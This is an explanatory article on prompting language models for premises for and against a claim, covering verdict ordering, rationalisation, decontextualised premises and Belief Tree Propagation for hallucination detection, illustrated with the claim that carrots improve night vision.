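# Asking language models for premises for and against a claim, and whether the premises only justify the model's verdict

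## What it means to ask a model for premises

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. People often ask a model whether a statement, called the claim, is true, and often also ask for reasons to accept or reject it. A premise is a statement that serves as a reason for or against the claim, and the verdict is the model's judgement that the claim is true, false or uncertain. Researchers have built error detectors and fact-checking systems around lists of premises. Some hold that a model's reasons can correct its verdict, while others hold that the reasons mostly justify a verdict the model would have given anyway.

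For the claim "Eating carrots improves night vision," a supporting premise would be that the body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots, and that the eye needs vitamin A to see in dim light. A refuting premise would be that carrots do not improve the sight of people who already get enough vitamin A.

Both premises are true. In *Recovery from impaired dark adaptation in nightblind pregnant Nepali women*, Haskell, Pandey and colleagues (2005) gave night-blind women vitamin A six days a week for six weeks, which some of them got from carrots. The minimum light needed to make the women's pupils contract fell about fivefold, to the level of women without night blindness. The carrot group's improvement did not differ significantly from that of the women who ate liver or took a supplement. But the University of Texas at Austin's *Does eating carrots give you night vision?* finds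 no benefit for people who already have enough vitamin A, and Smithsonian magazine's *Carrots Can't Help You See in the Dark* reaches the same conclusion about the average person. An eye specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* explains that a body with enough beta-carotene often stops converting it to vitamin A.

So the right verdict depends on who is eating the carrots, which the claim doesn't specify. A model could answer either "true" or "false" and then list accurate premises.

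### What people use the lists for

One use of premises is to catch a model's own false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, have a model write statements that support or contradict a suspect sentence, then compare the model's confidence in each. If the model rates the carrot claim as probably true and a premise that contradicts it as almost certainly true, the two ratings conflict, and the claim is more likely to be wrong than the premise.

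Fact-checkers face the same task with claims that people make, and the source of the premises matters here. Some systems put evidence into the prompt and ask the model to reason from it. Others rely on what the model learned in training, so their premises come without a source document. The claim-checking system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) works this second way. Freedman and colleagues also want the list of premises to explain the verdict, because they have in mind fields like health and finance, where information is often incomplete or conflicting and a bare "false" is of little use.

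Premises can also go to a person who has to make up their own mind, though they may not help. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), people correctly judged whether a model's answer was right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's justification. Language models judging without step-by-step reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. Justifications seem to help most when the judge does badly without them.

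### Why the order of writing matters

Most language models write from left to right. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with that token included. It can write a correction later, but it cannot change what it has already written.

Write C for the claim, V for the verdict and R for the list of premises. When the verdict comes first, the probability of the whole answer splits like this:

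P(V, R given C) = P(V given C) × P(R given C and V)

When the premises come first, it splits the other way:

P(R, V given C) = P(R given C) × P(V given C and R)

In the first line, the term for the verdict does not contain R, so the verdict is the same however good or bad the premises turn out to be. The term for the premises contains V, so once the model has written "false", the most likely continuation is a reason why the claim is false.

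Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured something close to how strongly earlier text affects later text, using long factual answers. A statement was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported statement than when it followed a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model of one family, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with about thirteen times as many parameters. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, but an error raised the risk of another by more. Those answers were not lists of premises, so the figures show the general tendency but not its size when a model is asked for premises. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is more directly relevant. It found that models justified wrong answers with false claims that they could identify as false when asked separately.

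The reasoning a model writes after its verdict does not always support that verdict. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that made the model work through the situation before recommending anything, it gave the right answer, drive, in all 20 trials. With the same reasoning steps inside a longer prompt that included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In one reply the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, too late to affect the answer it had given. Jo attributes the failures to the model writing its answer before its reasoning. This fits that reply well, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many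 other ways.

On ordinary fact-checking the effect of order can be small. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave models real-world claims along with evidence and asked for the verdict and its justification in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B got 69.7% right with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B got 89.5% and 88.0%, a slight difference in the opposite direction. These were single runs on a set of 500 claims, and gaps of that size could be chance. Qwen3-8B also had its thinking mode on, which means that it wrote out reasoning before the part of the reply that Devasier scored. For a model like that, "verdict first" describes the visible answer and not the order in which the model did the work. (Jo's trials ran with thinking off.)

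Diffusion language models are an exception to this. They start from blanks and can fill any position at any step, so readers cannot tell from the verdict's position in the text when the model fixed it. Devasier found that one such model, LLaDA-8B, fixed its verdict within the first few steps in either order.

### Four arrangements

Designers have put claim, premises and verdict together in four main ways.

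| Arrangement | What the premises can depend on | What they cannot depend on | Can they change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | The claim and the verdict already reached | A verdict that took them into account | No |
| Premises first, then verdict | The claim and any leaning the model already has | A written verdict | Yes, but the model may ignore them |
| Premises for both answers | The claim and the answer each premise has to defend | The model's own choice of which side to argue | Yes, if whoever decides uses them |
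| Verdict computed from scored premises | The claim and the side each premise has to argue | The final verdict, which does not exist until a formula produces it | Yes; together with their scores they determine it |

Verdict-first prompting has the model judge the claim and then argue for the side it chose. One prompt in *MArgE* (2025), a claim-checking system that pools arguments from several models, asks for mostly agreeing arguments if the model judges the claim more likely true, and mostly disagreeing ones if it judges the claim more likely false. The model can do this without writing down its judgement, in which case a reader sees a lopsided list but not the reason for it. The prompts that Hou and colleagues published are stricter and request premises for one side only, so a model that judges the carrot claim false never mentions the women in Nepal.

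Putting the premises first is a form of chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *ART* (2026), another claim-checking project, includes a plain version for comparison, in which the model thinks through the claim step by step and a second prompt repeats that reasoning and asks for "true or false". The premises come before any written verdict, but an unwritten one can still shape them, since the experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. A good premise also doesn't guarantee a matching verdict. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) read 100 answers from GPT-3, an early large model, and found a considerable number in which the explanation did not lead to the answer that followed it.

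Jung and colleagues address this with two-sided prompting, in which the model completes the claim once after "True, because" and once after "False, because". Each premise still follows a verdict, but the prompt supplies both verdicts. A model that would judge the claim false must therefore still produce a premise for it. A weak premise can mean that there is little to say for that side or that the model leaned the other way. The method also leaves open who or what makes the final decision, which could be a person, the same model, a second model or a calculation.

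In the last arrangement, a calculation determines the verdict. Freedman and colleagues have one model write arguments for and against a claim and another give each argument a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines the scores into a single number for the claim, and two cut-off points turn that number into "false", "uncertain" or "true". The claim starts from a neutral 0.5, so the model's opinion of it does not directly affect the result. That opinion can still affect it indirectly, because a model assigns the scores. Freedman and colleagues also reward the argument writer during training when the computed verdict is correct, which could teach it to write stronger arguments for the side it predicts will win.

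### True, relevant, or the reason for the verdict

A reader can ask whether a premise is true, whether it is relevant to the claim, and whether it produced the model's verdict. The answers differ more often than one might expect.

During the Second World War, as Scientific American recounts, the British Ministry of Food credited carrots with the night-time successes of British pilots. The belief's origin in propaganda is very weak evidence against the claim, because propaganda can be true. A bolder version of the premise, that the government spread the story to hide its use of radar from the Germans, is itself uncertain. Information from one aviation museum supports it, but a curator at another disputes it.

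Now suppose that a model answers "false" and then writes, "Carrots do not improve the night vision of people who have enough vitamin A." This premise is true and bears directly on the claim, but it did not produce the verdict, because the model wrote it afterwards. The same fact, stored somewhere in the model, may have helped to produce the verdict, but the written sentence is not evidence of that. Producing premises to fit a verdict already reached is called rationalisation, and every premise in a rationalisation can be true. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Faithful reasons can still be false, as when a model writes that carrots contain a pigment that amplifies light inside the eye and concludes from this false premise that the claim is true.

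Whether it matters that the premises actually led to the model's verdict depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know about carrots can check the premises and ignore where they came from, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the model's future verdicts needs to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produce them.

### The basic measures

To judge whether a statement is true, many systems fall back on the model's own opinion, expressed as a confidence score from 0 to 1. Hou and colleagues put the words "True or False?" before the statement and used the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" as its next word. If those were 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Another method is to ask the model many times and use the share of yes answers as the score. With either method, a high score is weak evidence that the statement is true.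 In a sample of machine-written biographies, Hou and colleagues found that 65% of the true statements scored 0.9 or more, as did 32% of the false ones.

To check whether a premise is relevant to a claim, researchers often use an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Jung and colleagues used one that correctly labelled about 90% of a standard set of sentence pairs. This test is stricter than everyday relevance. "A lack of vitamin A can cause night blindness" is a sensible thing to mention in favour of carrots, but neither it nor the claim implies the other. The system that Hou and colleagues built discards a premise labelled neutral in both directions.

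The usual way to test whether a premise produced the verdict is to change or remove the premise, have the model finish its answer again, and see whether the verdict changes. No single score is enough to establish whether the premise produced it.

Papers commonly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a detector of false statements, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false statement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. When Hou and colleagues used the confidence score of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a detector on a set of science answers, its AUROC was 75.5%, meaning it ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. If nine statements in ten are true, a detector that flags nothing is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC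 is 50%. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model that gave every true statement a confidence of 0.99 and every false one 0.98 would score 100% despite being far too confident in the false ones.

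## Rules that let each premise be read and checked alone

A system that scores premises one at a time needs each premise to make sense on its own. Hou and colleagues ask their "True or False?" question about each premise in a separate request, and their entailment model receives only the premise and the claim. Nobody can say whether a premise such as "It restores normal vision in such cases" is true, because "it" and "such cases" are undefined.

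The prompts that generate the premises contain two rules. First, each premise must be clear and directly relevant to the claim, so that a reader can see the connection. Second, the model must write the full name of every person, event and object instead of using pronouns, so that each premise is self-contained. A self-contained premise is one that someone can understand and check without reading the claim or any other text.

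Breaking the second rule can distort the score. Llama 3 8B, one of the two models that Hou and colleagues tested, sometimes returned a request for more context instead of a judgement. They therefore changed the question to instruct the model to treat any statement that requires outside data or context as false. A true premise can then get a low score because it contains an unexplained "it". If it is a refuting premise, the low score counts slightly in the claim's favour, although nobody has found anything wrong with the premise.

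The entailment model handles unclear references a little better because it also receives the claim, so it may connect "it" with carrots. But it doesn't receive the rest of the list, so a premise that begins "For the same reason" still loses part of its meaning.

### From "he" to a full name

Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a machine-written biography of John Russell Reynolds. Its second sentence begins "He was born in London, the son of a barrister" and goes on to his education at Eton College and Trinity College, Cambridge. The system has to check this sentence and did not generate it as a premise, but a premise with the same fault needs the same repair.

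GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the sentence, with the whole paragraph in the prompt. It must find the words that depend on the rest of the paragraph, here "he", and replace them with the person's full name from the paragraph, since "Reynolds" alone could be many people. It may not add facts or change the meaning. The new sentence begins "John Russell Reynolds was born in London" and otherwise stays the same. If the system then splits the sentence into separate statements about his birthplace, his father and his education, each statement needs the full name again.

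A premise can still seem irrelevant to the claim after its pronoun is replaced. For example, replacing the pronoun in "The body turns it into vitamin A", a premise for the carrot claim, gives "The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A." Anyone can check that, but a reader who doesn't know that carrots contain beta-carotene won't see why it matters. "The body turns the beta-carotene in carrots into vitamin A" follows both rules.

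The ban on pronouns is stricter than it needs to be, because only pronouns that refer to something outside the sentence cause trouble. One of the sample premises in the prompts breaks the ban harmlessly. It argues against the carrot claim and ends "they do not enhance night vision beyond normal levels", but the same sentence has already named carrots.

### What it takes for a sentence to stand alone

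Researchers call this kind of rewriting decontextualisation. *Get the gist?* (2023) credits the word to Parikh and colleagues in 2020. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gave a general definition with two conditions. A reader must be able to interpret the new sentence without any context, and the new sentence must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original read in its context.

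"Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone" takes its main example from an article about Croatia at the football World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewritten version replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup", which readers of the original had to infer from the article. No pronoun marks that second gap, so a model that only looked for pronouns would miss it. In a hand count of 200 sentences, 7% needed a phrase that limits the whole statement, such as the festival at which a film won its prize. Another 3.5% contained a linking phrase like "for instance" that made no sense without the sentence before it.

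The definition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching the final implies "no", but the rewritten sentence doesn't have to convey that. A premise may be included because of the answer it implies, so a rule about relevance is useful alongside a rule about names.

People find this rewriting hard too. Choi and colleagues used Wikipedia because a pilot study had shown that news and literary text were harder, and within Wikipedia they found medical and mathematical articles harder than popular history. Even in Wikipedia, only about 30% of the sentences could stand alone unchanged, and small edits could not fix roughly 10%. Two of the researchers compared human and machine rewrites of 100 sentences and judged 78.5% of the human versions correct and sufficient, against 67.5% of the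 best model's. The model dates from 2021, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The human figure is more informative because it suggests that people disagree about how much a reader can be expected to know.

### Too little context and too much

A full name may still belong to several people. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If a model writes that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships, a checker may find a page about another Ann Jansson and wrongly accept the statement. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Also adding her date of birth and club makes the statement harder to confirm, because many pages that support the main fact don't mention those details.

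Gunjal and Durrett look for the version of a claim that identifies its subject while remaining compatible with as many supporting documents as possible. They measured the errors that result from including too little detail and from including too much.

To study excess context, researchers took ChatGPT answers containing 812 claims, broke them into short facts and had a model rewrite each fact to stand alone. "The album was released in 2018" might become a statement about a named compilation album, which adds the claim that the album is a compilation. When a rewrite added a second fact like this, the researchers generated an article supporting everything in the answer except that second fact. They then looked for cases where a checker accepted the short fact but rejected the longer version. They judged the added detail in these cases unnecessary in 1.7% of the dataset with a restrained rewriting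 prompt and in 9.6% with a looser one. Even at these low rates, an answer with dozens of facts could easily contain several such errors.

The test for missing context used 726 statements about people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The checker had to agree with the human label and find its support on the right person's page. Gunjal and Durrett also read 25 rewritten statements from each method.

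| Rewriting method | Average length in words | Checker's accuracy | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 68.7% | not rated | not rated |
| Looser prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 28% | 56% |
| Restrained prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Two-step method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 24% | 24% |

All three kinds of rewriting improved accuracy, and the prompt that most often added too much improved it the most. In Gunjal and Durrett's own two-step method, the model first checks whether several people share the name and what would tell them apart, such as a profession or a birth year, and then adds only that. This method best balanced improving accuracy with not adding too much, though with 25 statements per method, a single statement changes the result by four percentage points.

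Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that this method draws on the model's memory instead of the text, which can introduce errors. The objection is weaker for generated premises, which have no source text, but the detail meant to make a premise checkable can still be wrong.

Metropolitansky and Larson also argue that missing context matters when adding it would change the verdict, and they reject judging by eye whether a statement has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he said so on a podcast about electric vehicles, a checker who finds that he opposes rules for AI might call the statement false. A sentence about "the court" that helped to secure George W. Bush's presidency doesn't need to name the court, because only one fits.

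They tested this on answers from Microsoft Copilot. For each extracted statement, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on each version and compared the verdicts. They used two search set-ups and four extraction methods, all meant to produce statements that stand alone. Across these, the verdicts differed for between 11.5% and 13.5% of statements. Some of these differences may come from the searches, which can return different pages for the two versions.

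A newer proposal, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), keeps the context but separates it from the main fact. One example is the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The system stores the population as the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives all the parts together but can mark one as wrong, so a mistaken year doesn't count against the population figure. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also found that a rival method, which writes the context into full sentences, sometimes added information that the source did not contain.

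Splitting a statement into parts can make checking it less accurate. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the relevant evidence, checking each claim whole worked best. With the larger of two models, whole claims scored 86.2% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while their own system scored 85.9%. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. Most generated premises are about as short as these claims, which is a reason to write them well from the start rather than rely on splitting them later. But the result may not carry over, because a premise written from memory comes without evidence.

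### Ambiguity without pronouns

One failure that Hou and colleagues report involves a statement with no pronouns or unclear names. The statement was that adoption of Linux, a free operating system, is limited compared with systems like Windows and macOS. The model produced two reasonable premises showing that Linux is widely used, and gave both high confidence scores. These premises contradicted the statement, so the system rated it lower. Hou and colleagues suspect the statement is too vague to have a single right answer. It could refer to personal computers, where Linux has a small share, or to cloud computing, where it is common. If so, the premises were true and relevant, but they answered a different question from the one the statement's writer had in mind.

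*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies unclear questions in a way that also fits claims. In one type, the general meaning is clear but the exact interpretation depends on the reader's perspective, as with "adoption" in the Linux statement. Another type leaves out something the sentence needs. The carrot claim is an example, because its truth depends on whether the eater lacks vitamin A.

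"Eating carrots improves night vision" has to be split into two claims, one about people who lack vitamin A and one about everyone else. A rule to write out every name would not change the claim, because it contains no names.

The same gap makes it hard to say how a premise relates to the claim. The sample premise that carrots don't improve night vision "beyond normal levels" contradicts the claim for well-fed people, but is compatible with it for people whose vision is below normal and could return to normal. An entailment model has to assign the pair one label, and no single label is right for both groups.

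Filtering out unclear statements does not solve this either. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a model read each one without its source document. They discarded any that the model found ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." That removed about 42% of the examples. Further filtering left 1,749, and at least 9.1% of those turned out to be ambiguous when people and models tried to check them against the documents. In about 30% of the ambiguous cases the wording was the main problem, as with the Linux statement. The others mostly involved incomplete documents, background knowledge that a reader might lack, or rounded numbers.

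Even experts can read the same claim differently. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five clinicians to check health claims from Reddit against the abstracts of clinical trials. The researchers listed the patients, the treatment and the outcome for each claim, but the clinicians still disagreed about what the claims meant. For example, they could not tell whether a claim that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems meant immediate or gradual relief. In the last round, agreement on the verdict was 0.124 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That round had only five claims, and in 20 of the 25 judgements the clinician found no relevant trial, so unclear wording explains only part of the result. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checking system should ask people what they mean before it gives a verdict.

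### One sentence, no repeats, and permission to answer "none"

Limiting each premise to one sentence keeps a list readable, but a single sentence can make several assertions. The full sample premise about carrots makes three: carrots are rich in vitamin A, healthy vision requires vitamin A, and carrots don't raise night vision above normal. If the model gives the sentence a low score, nobody can tell which assertion caused it. A better rule would limit each premise to one assertion, along with any qualifiers it needs.

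Duplicate premises matter when a system treats each premise as separate evidence. Hou and colleagues bar repeated content when they split a statement into its parts, but their prompts for premises have no such rule. Their calculation treats the premises as independent once the truth of the claim is fixed, so the same fact in two wordings counts twice. *ART* raises a similar objection to scoring arguments in isolation, and instead has a judge model compare a supporting and an attacking argument while seeing the claim. Freedman and colleagues score arguments one at a time, but their scoring model also sees the claim and whether the argument supports or attacks it. Because the scorer sees the claim in both systems, an unclear pronoun is less likely to mislead it. But a person who looks up a single premise still needs it to make sense on its own.

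Letting a model answer "none" can spare it from inventing an argument when it has found no good one for a side, though the missing argument also affects a verdict computed from the list. In the prompts from Hou and colleagues, however, "none" follows from the verdict. The prompt for supporting premises includes the carrot claim as a worked example, in which the model judges the claim false and then writes that no supportive premises apply. A reader who took "none" as the result of a search would be misled, because a true supporting premise exists.

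Rules for rewriting an existing sentence can conflict, because they ask the model to preserve the wording and also to make the sentence understandable on its own. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a model copy each claim exactly, even if it is implausible or contradicts another, so that the checker doesn't receive a silently corrected version. The same prompt asks for standalone sentences, so a claim that contains "it" has to be rewritten. *FaithLens* (2025) first asks whether the claim can stand alone and, if it cannot, asks for the smallest possible change. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks the result afterwards, with separate questions about whether the references are explicit, whether the qualifiers are sufficient and whether the rewriting has added anything not in the source.

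A premise can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The sample premise that carrots are rich in vitamin A names its subject and is relevant, but carrots contain beta-carotene, not vitamin A itself. Because the premise is clear, a reader can look this up and correct it, but cannot tell from the wording whether the model chose the premise to fit its verdict.

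## The case that premises can correct the model's verdict

A model can be wrong about a claim but right about related statements. Hou and colleagues illustrate this with the true claim that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. Suppose a model gives the claim a confidence score of only 0.1. It gives 0.9 to the statement that less massive stars are cooler, which follows from the claim, and 0.1 to the statement that a surrounding nebula sets the temperature, which contradicts it. The three scores don't fit together, and the simplest repair is to raise the first.

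For this to work in general, the model's beliefs have to contradict each other where it makes mistakes, and the related statements have to be right more often than the claim. (A "belief" here is only the answer a model gives when someone asks it whether a statement is true.)

Contradictions among a model's probabilities are easy to find. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. The answers often allowed a guaranteed profit, which coherent probabilities never do, and they were less coherent when the events had more logical links between them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter test, in which the probabilities for a pair of statements must satisfy four inequalities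 at once. No model passed on more than 0.206% of pairs in any subject area, although the test allows almost no rounding error, so some of those failures may be slight.

A contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, though. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that answered that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with higher confidence for spiders. The paper's program, REFLEX, had the model write reasons for each answer, then reasons for those reasons, and label each one true or false. A solver then looked for the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty, and in this case it changed the spider claim to false. Over three sets of questions, REFLEX made the model's beliefs 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent but left overall accuracy about the same.

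### How Belief Tree Propagation builds its tree

The fullest version of the view is Belief Tree Propagation, which Hou and colleagues first posted in June 2024. They ran it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, both far weaker than current models. REFLEX used the model's confidence as the penalty for changing a label, whereas Belief Tree Propagation treats each confidence score as noisy evidence of whether the statement is true. A statement that the model rates as certain can therefore still come out as probably false.

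The claim under test is at the top of the tree. The model generates statements related to it, then statements related to those, to a depth of two. It can do this by decomposing a statement, correcting it or writing premises.

Decomposition splits a claim that contains several facts into separate statements. The program tries this first, and only on the original claim. If the claim doesn't split, the model chooses between correction and premises using a list of rules and examples.

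To correct a statement, the model turns its key fact into a question, answers that question five times with some randomness, and rewrites the statement to agree with each answer. One biography gave the historian Adiele Afigbo's dates as 1941 to 2006, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored those dates at 0.97. When it answered the open question, it produced 1937 to 2003, 1937 to 2006 and 1937 to 2009. The death years varied, so the high score did not reflect reliable information about when he died.

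The program can expand premises into a further layer of statements, whereas it leaves corrected statements alone because they resemble their parent so closely.

An entailment model then compares each premise or correction with the statement above it, once in each direction. If each implies the other, the program records them as equivalent. If only one implies the other, it records which one does. If the model finds a contradiction in either direction, the program records a contradiction. The program skips this check for decomposed statements, because together they are equivalent to the original.

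Finally, the program uses the "True or False?" question to give a confidence score to every statement except the corrected ones. The model has just offered those as answers, so the program saves time by setting their scores to 1.

### From confidence scores to a probability

Hou and colleagues tested how well the scores indicate whether a statement is true by comparing those that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to true and false statements in 120 of the machine-written biographies. The last column below assumes that a statement is as likely to be true as false before its score is known.

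| Confidence score | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or more | 65% | 32% | 0.67 |

A score of 0.8 therefore counts against a statement, because false statements received such scores more often than true ones. The same figures were used for Llama 3 8B and for scientific claims, although they came from one model's scores on biographies.

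The program also needs rules for how the truth of one statement affects the truth of another. If a premise entails the claim and the claim is false, the premise must be false. If the claim is true, the premise may be true or false, and the program gives each a probability of 0.5. A premise that contradicts the claim must be false if the claim is true, and has a 0.5 probability of being true if the claim is false.

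A recursive formula combines all this. Let u be a statement in the tree, S(u) its score, and z either "true" or "false". Write β(z, u) for the probability of seeing the scores of u and everything below it if the truth value of u is z. Then, with v standing for each statement directly below u and k for its possible truth values:

β(z, u) = P(S(u) given z) × the product over all v of [ the sum over k of β(k, v) × P(v is k given u is z) ]

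At the bottom of the tree, β is a share from the table, because there is nothing left to multiply. The program works upwards from there to the claim, whose chance of being true is β(true) ÷ (β(true) + β(false)). Decomposed statements need a different rule, because their truth values depend on each other. All the parts are true if the original claim is true, and at least one is false if the claim is false. In the second case, the program gives the same probability to every combination of truth values with at least one false part.

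A claim with a score of 0.95 has, on its own, a 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67 chance of being true. Now suppose we add two supporting premises that entail it, each also scored 0.95.

If the claim is true, each premise contributes 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485. If the claim is false, both premises are false and each contributes 0.32.

β(true) = 0.65 × 0.485 × 0.485 = 0.153

β(false) = 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.033

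The claim's chance of being true rises to 0.153 ÷ 0.186, or 0.82. With two refuting premises at the same score, the 0.485 and the 0.32 change places, and the chance falls to 0.47. The premises' own scores matter too:

| What the model adds to a claim scored 0.95 | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 |
| Two supporting premises, each scored 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Two supporting premises, each scored 0.1 | 0.50 |
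| Two refuting premises, each scored 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Two refuting premises, each scored 0.1 | 0.81 |

These changes are small because the program has learned to give little weight to any one score. In the star example, the same arithmetic raises the probability of the claim, which is true, from 0.29 to 0.43. This is an improvement, but the claim is still rated more likely false than true.

### The model judges the claim before it writes the premises

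The star example has one statement that follows from the claim and another that contradicts it. The verdict-first prompts that Hou and colleagues published would not normally produce such a pair. The model first judges the claim and, if it judges the claim true, explains why. Those explanations become the supporting premises. The model gets a second prompt, to explain why the claim is false, only if it judges the claim false, and those explanations become the refuting premises. Hou and colleagues say that better prompts may exist and leave the search for them to later work.

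Suppose a claim is false but the model scores it at 0.95. If the model also judges the claim true in the first prompt, it writes supporting premises. If it then scores those premises at 0.95, the formula raises the claim's probability of being true from 0.67 to 0.82, which increases confidence in a wrong verdict. The formula can't account for this because it has no term for how the model came to write premises for one side. It treats the two premises as if they were chosen without knowledge of the verdict.

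Correction is still possible because the model judges the claim twice, and the two judgments can disagree. The score comes from the bare question "True or False?", while the verdict that decides which premises to write comes from a longer prompt with instructions and worked examples. Hou and colleagues show this with a claim about water at high altitude, part of which was that water can freeze slightly below 0°C at higher elevations. The intended meaning, that the freezing point falls, is wrong, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the statement at 0.99. In response to the premise prompts, however, it wrote two premises refuting the statement, that the freezing temperature is the same at any elevation and that experiments show water freezing at 0°C under normal conditions. It scored these at 0.97 and 0.99. With two high-scoring refuting premises, as in the table above, the statement's chance of being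 true drops from 0.67 to 0.47.

The score was corrected by a second verdict, which the model had reached before it wrote any premise. The premises carried that verdict into the calculation, and their scores gave it some weight. A simpler program could have asked the model for its verdict in both ways and compared the answers.

A disagreement also doesn't always mean that the model's verdict is the better one. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make forecasts ten times less coherent, so two prompts may produce different verdicts because of their wording alone. In the Linux case from the previous section, the model scored the claim at only 0.37 but then judged it true, which matches the dataset's label. The model wrote the premises that ended up counting against the claim as support for it.

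Low scores on the premises can also counter a wrong verdict. A model that has wrongly judged a claim true may give its own supporting premises low scores when it judges them one at a time. With two such premises scored at 0.1, the claim's score falls from 0.67 to 0.50. This case comes closest to the view that premises can correct the verdict, because the related statements themselves reveal the mistake.

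### When the errors come together

Hou and colleagues expect a larger tree to correct most mistakes, as long as the errors in the scores are "sporadic". But the same model writes the premises, scores them and judges the claim, and a gap in its knowledge can affect all three.

A supporting premise that really entails a false claim must itself be false. According to the table of scores, 32% of false statements still receive 0.9 or more. Two false premises will both score that high about 10% of the time if the errors are independent (0.32 × 0.32), and 32% of the time if they always occur together. The true figure could be higher than 32%, because the model has just written these premises to defend its own verdict and probably scores them higher than an average false statement.

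The rest of the freezing-point tree shows errors occurring together. The other part of the claim was that low pressure makes water freeze at lower temperatures. The model correctly rejected this, with a score of 0.10. It then wrote two true premises refuting it, that a rise in pressure lowers the freezing point and that the opposite belief is a misconception, but wrongly rejected both, with scores of 0.19 and 0.06.

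Hou and colleagues say that the whole claim ends up with a low probability. But their published scores and tables give about 0.62 if the entailment model labelled all four premises as contradictions, compared with 0.59 for the two parts of the claim without any premises. The good pair of premises lowered the probability, but the badly scored pair raised it by more, so together the premises made a false claim look slightly more likely to be true.

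Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the assumption more broadly. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and asked each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if every new reply had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Errors that varied between replies became much rarer as models grew larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

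One of the detectors they tried was the probability a model gives to "True" when it checks its own answer, which is essentially the score that Belief Tree Propagation uses. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 9 to 15 percentage points lower for self-consistent errors than for other errors. The lowest was 52.9%, barely better than guessing. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, also warns that self-consistency checks fail when a model is overconfident about a fact.

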